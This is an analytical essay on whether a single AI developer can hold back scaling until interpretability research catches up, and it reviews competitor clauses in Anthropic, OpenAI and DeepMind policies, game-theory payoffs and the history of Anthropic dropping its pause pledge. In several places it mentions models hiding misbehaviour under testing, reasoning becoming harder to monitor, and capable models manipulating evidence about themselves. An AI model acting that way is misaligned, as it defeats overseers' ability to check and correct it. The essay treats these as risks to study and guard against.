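# Can one AI developer hold back scaling until interpretability catches up while its rivals do not?

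## What an interpretability condition on scaling is, and why rivals matter

An interpretability condition is a rule that lets an AI developer train more capable models only once people understand the inner workings of its existing models to some stated standard. People propose such rules because companies know how to build AI systems that write software and prove theorems, but mostly cannot explain how those systems arrive at a given output. However, several companies are competing to build the most capable models, and one that waits may fall behind.

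### Interpretability and scaling

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so somebody put each of its behaviours there. To make an AI model, companies instead set up a large network of numbers, and an automatic training process adjusts the numbers until the network performs well on a great deal of data. Nobody chooses the billions of numbers that result. Interpretability is research that explains what happens inside such a model, rather than only observing its inputs and outputs.

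Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sketched the history of interpretability in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Early researchers found single neurons (the basic units of the network) in image models that responded to recognisable things. One neuron detected cars, partly by drawing on another that detected wheels. In language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because the network holds more concepts than it has neurons. A technique called the sparse autoencoder partly separates these by finding combinations of neurons, called features, that each stand for one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also follow some chains of features. When a user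 asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". By the spring of 2025, researchers had traced a few such chains by hand, out of the millions they expected to exist.

Testing a model's behaviour is much easier than any of this, and developers do a lot of it. But good conduct under test is weak evidence if the model might be hiding what it is doing. Amodei compares such testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before answering, but this seems to be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the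 written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* defines scaling as increasing the capabilities of AI systems through either more training compute or better algorithms. A condition on scaling needs this definition rather than the common, narrower one, which covers only bigger training runs. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A company that froze only its training compute could therefore, a year later, train a model that would have needed about six times as much compute at the start.

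### What the rule would have to specify

The nearest thing to an interpretability condition at a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest existing level of capability) is a passage in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions at each level, and Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for the precautions it had in place. For the fourth level, Anthropic wrote that the precautions might include using interpretability "to demonstrate mechanistically" that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Together, these statements amount to a conditional promise by Anthropic to pause until it could use interpretability to show this. The promise was loose, because Anthropic had not yet written the fourth level and mentioned interpretability only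 as an example of what it "may require". The company has since dropped the pledge to pause.

A firmer rule would need more detail. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that any credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. For an interpretability condition, the hard part is specifying what lifts it, since there is no agreed way to prove that someone understands a model. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* proposes one possible test, as a rule for all developers. Before going further with a powerful model, its developers would have to predict its outputs on a set of test prompts, down to the probability it gives each next word or word fragment, with an average error below a fixed limit. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well. The hope is that nobody could pass without understanding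 the model. The test is demanding, and it measures understanding only indirectly, because a developer might predict everyday outputs very well and still miss the rare dangerous one.

Research has also moved away from the most ambitious standard. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering whole models to narrower problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term attempt to fully understand models' mechanisms towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. A developer that made full understanding its condition for scaling would now be waiting for something that two of the leading teams no longer treat as their main goal. Reliable detection of hidden misbehaviour, for example, would be a condition closer to what those teams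 are trying to build.

A developer that must pass any test before it can resume work has a motive to train its models to pass. Amodei warns against doing this with interpretability. Interpretability is valuable because it is an independent check, like an exam whose questions the student has not seen, and training a model directly on what the tools show destroys that independence. An interpretability condition therefore probably needs an outside evaluator, or at least a rule against optimising models for the test.

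### The argument that understanding may come too late

The case for making scaling wait relies heavily on Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, although he does not reach that conclusion in it. He argues that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers who cannot see how a model works cannot predict when it will act against their intentions. They also cannot find all the tricks that would make it give out dangerous knowledge, except by stumbling on them one at a time. Amodei put a reliable "MRI for AI" five to ten years away, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Interpretability and model intelligence are therefore in a race, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for people not to know how such powerful systems work.

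His requests are modest compared with his worry. He wants more scientists to work on interpretability and other companies to put more resources into it. He wants governments to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, but he opposes mandatory tests for now because the field is too young for legislators to know what to require. He also wants the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He writes that if democracies held a lead of a year or two, they might "spend" part of it letting interpretability mature before building the most powerful systems.

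Amodei does not commit Anthropic in the essay to holding back a model until interpretability is good enough, or ask any rival to do so. Anthropic's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is a research target, and he attaches no consequence to missing it. In a footnote he is "quite skeptical" that any slowdown is possible, even among companies within democratic countries, given how much money is at stake. His one exception is that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and he expects interpretability to be the most likely source of that evidence. This is awkward for anyone who wants a pause, because the evidence needed to justify it would probably come from the research it is supposed to make time for.

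Amodei makes a good case that understanding AI models is valuable and behind schedule. His argument gives less support to a hard threshold, since he also says that the matter is not all-or-nothing and that every advance in interpretability improves the odds. If so, any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and slowing down alone would bring part of the benefit. His evidence that the tools already work is also thin. In one Anthropic experiment, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those found interpretability tools useful, but this doesn't show how they would have done without the tools.

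Amodei has since moved some way towards restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he called for "pacing", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Neither essay makes interpretability the test for going ahead, though the second includes developers' ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

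### Alone, by agreement or by law

A developer can adopt an interpretability condition for itself, whatever its rivals do. A company can adopt this kind of unilateral condition quickly and can usually drop it just as fast. Anthropic described its 2023 policy as one it was "unilaterally adopting", in the hope that others would copy it. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a vaguer promise of the same type, that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (reviewed in Mowshowitz, *An Alien Mind*, 2026). He added that broader interventions were required. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (reported in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic acted alone again that November,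 when it put off training its next model for at least six weeks. It cited security and alignment as its reasons, but not interpretability (announcement excerpted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

Several developers can instead agree to wait under the same conditions. Each gives up less because its main rivals stop too, but it has to trust that they have stopped. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

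A government can also impose the condition by law. Companies then cannot opt out, and a regulator can punish those that cheat. A law that covers every frontier developer is a common rule, meaning a limit that binds them all. A national law may well not cover every developer, and Amodei's outline of American legislation relies on diplomacy for foreign ones.

### Two developers and a table

A small example shows why rivals matter so much. Suppose that there are only two frontier developers, A and B, and that each must either wait for interpretability or continue scaling. All the numbers here are invented. If both make the same choice, each earns 10 from its business. If one continues while the other waits, the one that continues earns 16 and the one that waits earns 4. Continuing also creates a chance of catastrophe: 10% if one developer continues, 20% if both do, and none if both wait. A catastrophe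 costs each developer 20, including one that waited. Subtracting the expected loss gives these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A continues** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Both developers prefer the top left cell, where each gets 10, to the bottom right, where each gets 6. But if B waits, A gets 14 by continuing and 10 by waiting. If B continues, A gets 6 by continuing and 2 by waiting. Continuing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both continue and end up worse off than if both had waited.

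Now change one number. Let a catastrophe cost each developer 100 instead of 20:

| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | −6, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, −6 | −10, −10 |

Waiting is now better for A whatever B does. Even if B continues, A loses 6 by waiting and 10 by continuing. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 60, because continuing always brings in 6 more from business and adds 10 percentage points of risk, and 10% of 60 is 6. A developer that thinks a catastrophe would be that bad should therefore wait out of self-interest, even alone and without an agreement or law.

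That result depends heavily on A's marginal risk of 10 points, which is the risk A adds to what others already create. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is still 100, but one developer continuing alone creates an 18% chance of catastrophe, against 20% for two. If B continues, A removes only 2 points of risk by waiting, worth 2, and loses 6 in business, so A should continue. If B waits, A would add 18 points of risk by continuing, a loss of 18, so A should wait. Each developer now does whatever it expects the other to do. Anthropic states roughly this preference. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, but says that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" and mainly changes who is in front.

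The example also assumes that waiting reduces the risk. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones to come, but that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now. If researchers understood models no better after the delay, the outcome in the top left cell would only postpone the danger.

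Real developers don't know their own numbers, so arguments about lone restraint have to rest on other evidence. Written policies, the record of what companies did under pressure, and legal devices that make a promise harder to break all bear on whether a promise to wait holds. Most of that record concerns pauses for safety in general and applies only partly to waiting for interpretability, since a company can often fix a security flaw on its own schedule but cannot schedule a scientific advance. The policies also contain competitor clauses, which let a developer relax a safeguard because of what a rival has done or is about to do. Their wording shows how easily a company could use them, and game theory helps to judge whether such an exit makes the promise meaningless or makes it feasible in the first place. The companies' record and formal models of races also provide evidence on whether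 rivals respond to one company's restraint by slowing down or by speeding up. The amount of risk that a lone wait removes is the hardest to observe. The evidence on it comes from simulations and from estimates of how long a leading developer could wait before a rival caught up and how long interpretability would need.

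## What developers' written policies say about rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first document of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has substantially changed the policy's provisions on rivals twice, each time giving itself more room to go ahead.

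### Three versions of Anthropic's promise

Alongside its 2023 pledge to pause, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In a footnote, it said it would judge how dangerous a model was by comparison with a world that had no other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could relax its safeguards if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, because its model would then do less harm, but a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model would not justify relaxing them. The rule was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom".

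Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". It had in mind a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and when AI would help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards would be unlikely to qualify.

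Version 2 made the exception much wider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Williams and Freund trace the wider exception to this version. It appears as a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

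Under version 2.0, the exception no longer required the rival to be a rogue state, or even to have done anything yet, and Anthropic no longer had to consult governments. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to treat a model as acceptable because others were just as dangerous, but it now gave much the same argument as its reason for an exception. The exception was in a footnote to a line about how Anthropic approves changes to the policy, where few readers would look for it. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest edition, lists eleven notable changes for version 2.0 but omits the change to this exception.

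Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and some outside readers lost trust in the company as a result. Its main reason was that one company's restraint may achieve little, but Anthropic also gave more practical reasons in its announcement. The political climate had turned against regulation, some of the safeguards for very capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not settled whether the risk was high. Ambiguity would probably be a bigger problem for an interpretability condition, since researchers have less practice measuring understanding than capability.

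For each level of capability, Anthropic now sets out what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two differ widely at the threshold for automated research, where AI begins to speed up AI development dramatically. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish what it finds. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that the models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, whether through users backed by major states, thieves, or insiders up to the chief executive, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic promises to do the work in its own plan but not to achieve the results it recommends for the industry, and writes of those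 recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They add that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place.

### Appendix A, clause by clause

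An appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" uses three scenarios to describe when Anthropic would still have to hold back. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of them applies, and will then have to use its judgement.

The "Anthropic in the lead" provision applies when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This is the closest Anthropic comes in its current policy to promising to pause alone. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If the closest rival needed four months to catch up, Anthropic would have to wait four months at most, even if making the safety argument took two years.

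One case in Anthropic's policy, "Competitors have strong safety measures," applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If even one of those competitors cannot, the case does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic must at least match those competitors' overall risk reduction, and must delay until it can.

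"General upleveling" is milder. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything. For example, if Google DeepMind found a much better way to detect hidden misbehaviour by looking inside a model, Anthropic would have to try to adopt something as good, but could keep scaling in the meantime.

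None of these scenarios requires Anthropic to delay when a rival is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when a unilateral condition is hardest to keep. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it says in the current appendix that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But the company would have had that freedom anyway, and being free to pause is much weaker than the promise it made in 2023.

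Much depends on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The determination may bring the lead scenario closer, because that scenario covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". The scenario also requires clear evidence that competitors are well behind, and Zinner reports no such finding.

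The threshold is also hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If a duty to delay depends on an estimate like this, whoever makes the estimate largely decides whether the duty applies.

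The closest successor to the old escape clause is outside Appendix A, in the rules for the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic can conclude that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly because other developers pose the risk regardless. It must then discuss how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about other developers plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Anthropic must explain itself much more fully than under version 2, but it has not named a level of risk at which it would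 stop accepting the argument.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has had a competitor clause since April 2025, when it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the accompanying post, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism almost immediately.

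OpenAI's provision is stricter than the footnote in version 2 of Anthropic's policy. It applies only after a rival has released something, and OpenAI must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet that requirement.

The clause may not last in this form. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

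Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if only some developers adopted them, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic adopted much the same position a year later and gave more detail about when it would act.

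The table compares the provisions that let Anthropic or OpenAI relax a safeguard, or stop waiting, because of other developers.

| Provision | Rival conduct | Proof needed | Who decides | What it must disclose | Minimum left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, emergency clause (2023) | A bad actor is about to cause a catastrophe | A compelling case | Anthropic, consulting governments | Its case, as far as possible | None stated |
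| Anthropic, footnote (2025) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | None stated | Anthropic | The overall level of risk | None stated |
| Anthropic, end of a lead (2026) | A rival closes the gap | Anthropic's belief that its lead has gone | Anthropic | Nothing specific to this case | Anthropic's plans for itself |
| Anthropic, marginal-risk argument (2026) | Other developers pose similar risks | A comparison with competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if the argument is major | The comparison, its role, the benefits and Anthropic's advocacy, with some redactions | Anthropic's plans for itself |
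| OpenAI, competitor clause (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | OpenAI | That it is making an adjustment | More protection than the rival has |

In every row, the developer itself judges what its rivals have done. Anthropic invites outside experts to review some of its Risk Reports. They may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a model.

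### Where interpretability comes in

Anthropic has never adopted a policy that makes further training depend on interpretability. Even in its 2023 sketch of the fourth safety level, it listed interpretability alongside alignment training and model evaluation, so interpretability would have been only part of the evidence for going ahead.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy still left the fourth level for a future update. It did include a pause on training, but with a different condition, security against theft. If a model in training became capable enough to need the third level of security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place. It could then resume, even if it had not yet met the standard for releasing the model.

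In version 3, Anthropic plans to make interpretability a meaningful part of its alignment assessments at the automated-research threshold. Plans like this belong to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) by January 2027. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's public reward scheme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October and removed the goal from the list. If it had missed the date, it would have had to report this publicly, but it would not have had to stop any training. The same would be true of a missed interpretability goal.

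Interpretability could still become a condition indirectly. In the lead scenario, Anthropic needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Elsewhere in the policy, it warns that very capable AI systems might manipulate much of the evidence about themselves. It is hard to see how anyone could make a strong argument about such a model without looking inside it. Anthropic might therefore have to wait for interpretability, but only until a rival caught up.

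### The marginal-risk argument

Competitor clauses rest on the idea that the risk added by any one developer may be small. Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, it argues, and the careful developer would lose some influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

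Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 change at first but came to accept much of this. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Keeping both the pledge and the escape clause would have given the company a reason to claim that it added little to the risk, even if that was false. They preferred that the company say honestly what it would do.

The argument assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, which may be wrong. Williams and Freund think a real pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead would have the same effect.

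The argument is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. If one company already offers a model that gives anyone who asks help with biological weapons, a second such model adds little risk, because a terrorist can already use the first. The argument is weaker for loss of control over AI, because each company's misaligned model is a separate source of risk. If each of two models has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. The second developer therefore adds 9 percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one. Real models probably share some flaws, which would make the added risk smaller but rarely negligible.

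Hidden misalignment is one of the main dangers that interpretability could help with. A developer whose rivals lack similar measures therefore has a weaker excuse for dropping an interpretability condition than for relaxing its safeguards against weapons misuse.

### When everyone's addition is small

Suppose that six developers each have a model with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, again independently, and that each regards adding less than 3 percentage points to the total risk as negligible. The chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 16.7%. If one developer withdrew, it would fall to 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14.1%. Each developer can truthfully report that it adds only about 2.6 points, so all six go ahead despite the total risk of 16.7%.

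The result can be worse for misuse. Suppose a terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so the chance of a catastrophe is 15% whether one such model exists or six. If six developers each offer one, no single developer can lower that chance by withdrawing, so each developer's marginal risk is zero even though the total risk is 15%.

OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk would not prevent this, because each developer's adjustment meets the condition on its own. Anthropic's present rules would at least make the total public, since the company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its 2023 footnote would have addressed the problem directly, because each developer in the misuse example adds the full 15 points when compared with a world that has no other advanced AI.

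The simplest fix is to return to that baseline, and another is to set an absolute limit. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended that companies adopt absolute risk thresholds and that a government agency or industry body eventually standardise them. If the limit for the whole industry were 3%, each of the six developers could have about half a percentage point, and a model with a 3% chance of catastrophe would far exceed its share. An easier step would be for any developer that relies on the marginal-risk argument to publish the combined risk from every developer that could use the same argument. In the first example, it would have to publish 16.7% alongside its own 2.6%.

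A company that keeps to an absolute limit alone has to stop while its rivals carry on, which is the difficulty that led Anthropic to abandon such limits. They work better in a shared rule. A single developer could still use one as a backstop, by naming a level of total risk above which it would no longer justify continuing on the grounds that its own models add little risk.

### When two clauses cite each other

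If two developers, A and B, both had Anthropic's version 2 footnote, each could lower its safeguards once the other was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. If A heard a rumour that B was about to cut its safeguards, and cut its own in anticipation, B would face a rival without equivalent safeguards. B would then cut too, making the rumour true, and each developer could correctly cite the other. Without the rumour, both might have kept their safeguards indefinitely under the same wording.

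OpenAI's wording is safer, because it requires that the rival has already released something and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. If two developers with this clause knew the facts about each other, neither could use it to go below the other. But they may well get the facts wrong. In a hypothetical example, safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and developers A and B both start at 10. Each underestimates the other's safeguards by 2 points, regards them as not comparable to its own, and drops to 1 point above its estimate. A thinks B is at 8 and moves down to 9. B then thinks A is at 7 and moves down to 8. If they keep taking turns, B reaches 0 on the tenth move, and at every step the developer that moved believed it was still the more careful of the two.

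A fixed minimum would keep safeguards from falling below that level, whatever the developers believed about each other. Independent checks on the rival's safeguards would reduce the error that drives the decline. Developers could also agree not to cite a rival's cut as grounds for their own if the rival made it under a similar clause, so that cuts could not justify each other. If every cut expired after a few months unless the developer proved its case again, safeguards could rise again.

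Anthropic's Appendix A has the opposite weakness. Its scenarios only add duties, so two developers that both adopted it could not use it to lower each other's standards, but both could remain at a low standard. Under "Competitors have strong safety measures", each must match the other once the other can argue strongly that its risks are contained. The scenario requires nothing of either developer if neither can make that argument. One of them could break the deadlock by meeting the higher standard for, say, six months and promising to continue if its rivals had followed by then. Anthropic could also tighten the existing scenarios by listing which competitors count, stating how many months make a significant lead, and letting an outsider judge both.

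The burden of proof would matter even more for an interpretability condition. Outsiders can test a rival's safeguards against weapons misuse by trying to get round them, but they cannot easily find out how well the rival understands its own models, and the rival may have commercial reasons not to show them. If a developer had to wait only when it had strong evidence that its rivals understood their models equally well, it would almost never have to wait. A stricter clause would let it stop waiting only after someone had shown that a rival had trained a more capable model without passing a stated interpretability test. That clause would be harder to abuse, but developers have yet to agree on such a test.

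## What developers did when a pause would have cost them

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted almost two and a half years and never forced the company to pause. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, when keeping it looked likely to become very expensive. Since then, OpenAI has cancelled a planned model release, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model. All of these decisions concerned safety in general, and as far as the companies have said, none depended on how well anyone understood a model's internals.

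### How Anthropic came to drop its pledge

The change took about a year. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he began pushing for it in February 2025, the month after he joined Anthropic full-time, and that he led the work on the new version. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the board approved the new version only shortly before it came out. In public, Anthropic had continued to present the old policy as an example to the industry. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei contrasted his company's record with that of its competitors and said that its commitments "have held up pretty well".

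Anthropic's official explanation was mostly about rivals. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competitors had not yet put Anthropic in that position, and Anthropic writes in the new policy that the situation it warns of "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation, so nobody knows what its rivals would have done if it had paused.

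Karnofsky, by contrast, says the revision was first and foremost about fixing design flaws. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from government-backed thieves once its models reached a certain point, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He writes that such a slowdown might be worthwhile if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, which he finds implausible. The requirement was a design flaw only because Anthropic couldn't wait until it was able to meet it, and competition was a large part of the reason.

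Under the pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. An interpretability condition would create the same pressure, and probably more of it, since people can argue almost indefinitely about whether they understand a model well enough. Karnofsky treats this pressure as a reason to remove the requirement to stop or slow down, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company make the judgement.

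The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour in one area. The company had committed to making its models very hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Meeting that goal required busy people in many departments to cooperate, some of whom had other ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's defences ended up stronger than they would have been without the policy, though he is unsure whether they deserved so much of the company's energy. He concludes that a public target motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable. On that view, a developer might do well to promise a reliable method for detecting one kind of hidden misbehaviour. A promise to wait until it fully understood its models would be more like the security standard that Anthropic abandoned.

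### Whether the pledge was ever meant to bind

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He and METR wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea already suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression of a firmer promise.

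Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objects that employees gave that impression deliberately and often. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company could not back out of later. At events, he recalls, some said they were ready to pause if Anthropic couldn't protect itself from state-backed hackers. Most of those conversations were private, but Mowshowitz reproduces one written exchange. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy made the conditions clear, not that they would never change. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction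 market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, defended the new policy but conceded much of the complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement by making the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, had suggested that Anthropic used the pledge to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the pledge had played some role in recruiting, but said its purpose had been to bring such rules closer to becoming law by showing that they worked.

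It seems that Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy, and that people reasonably relied on it anyway. They may have chosen jobs or withheld criticism because of it. A rival deciding whether to match a pause would also have to rely on such a promise, and would now have less reason to.

Not all critics wanted Anthropic to keep the pledge. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should face consequences. Karnofsky dislikes this attitude because he thinks treating every loosening as dishonourable makes mistakes hard to correct. Mowshowitz answers that the critics' anger was the enforcement mechanism, because nothing else would have penalised Anthropic for changing its mind.

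Reputation was a fairly weak check on breaking promises, at least where money was concerned. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. By then, some people who follow the company closely had stopped believing its promises, and a few, Mowshowitz reports, said that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that whenever one had promised to do something expensive for safety later, it had backed out when the time came. The only exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to join Google and have an ethics board. The broken promise clearly hurt Anthropic's reputation with such critics, but it did not stop the offering. Any harm to recruitment or political influence would be harder to see.

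### OpenAI cancels a release

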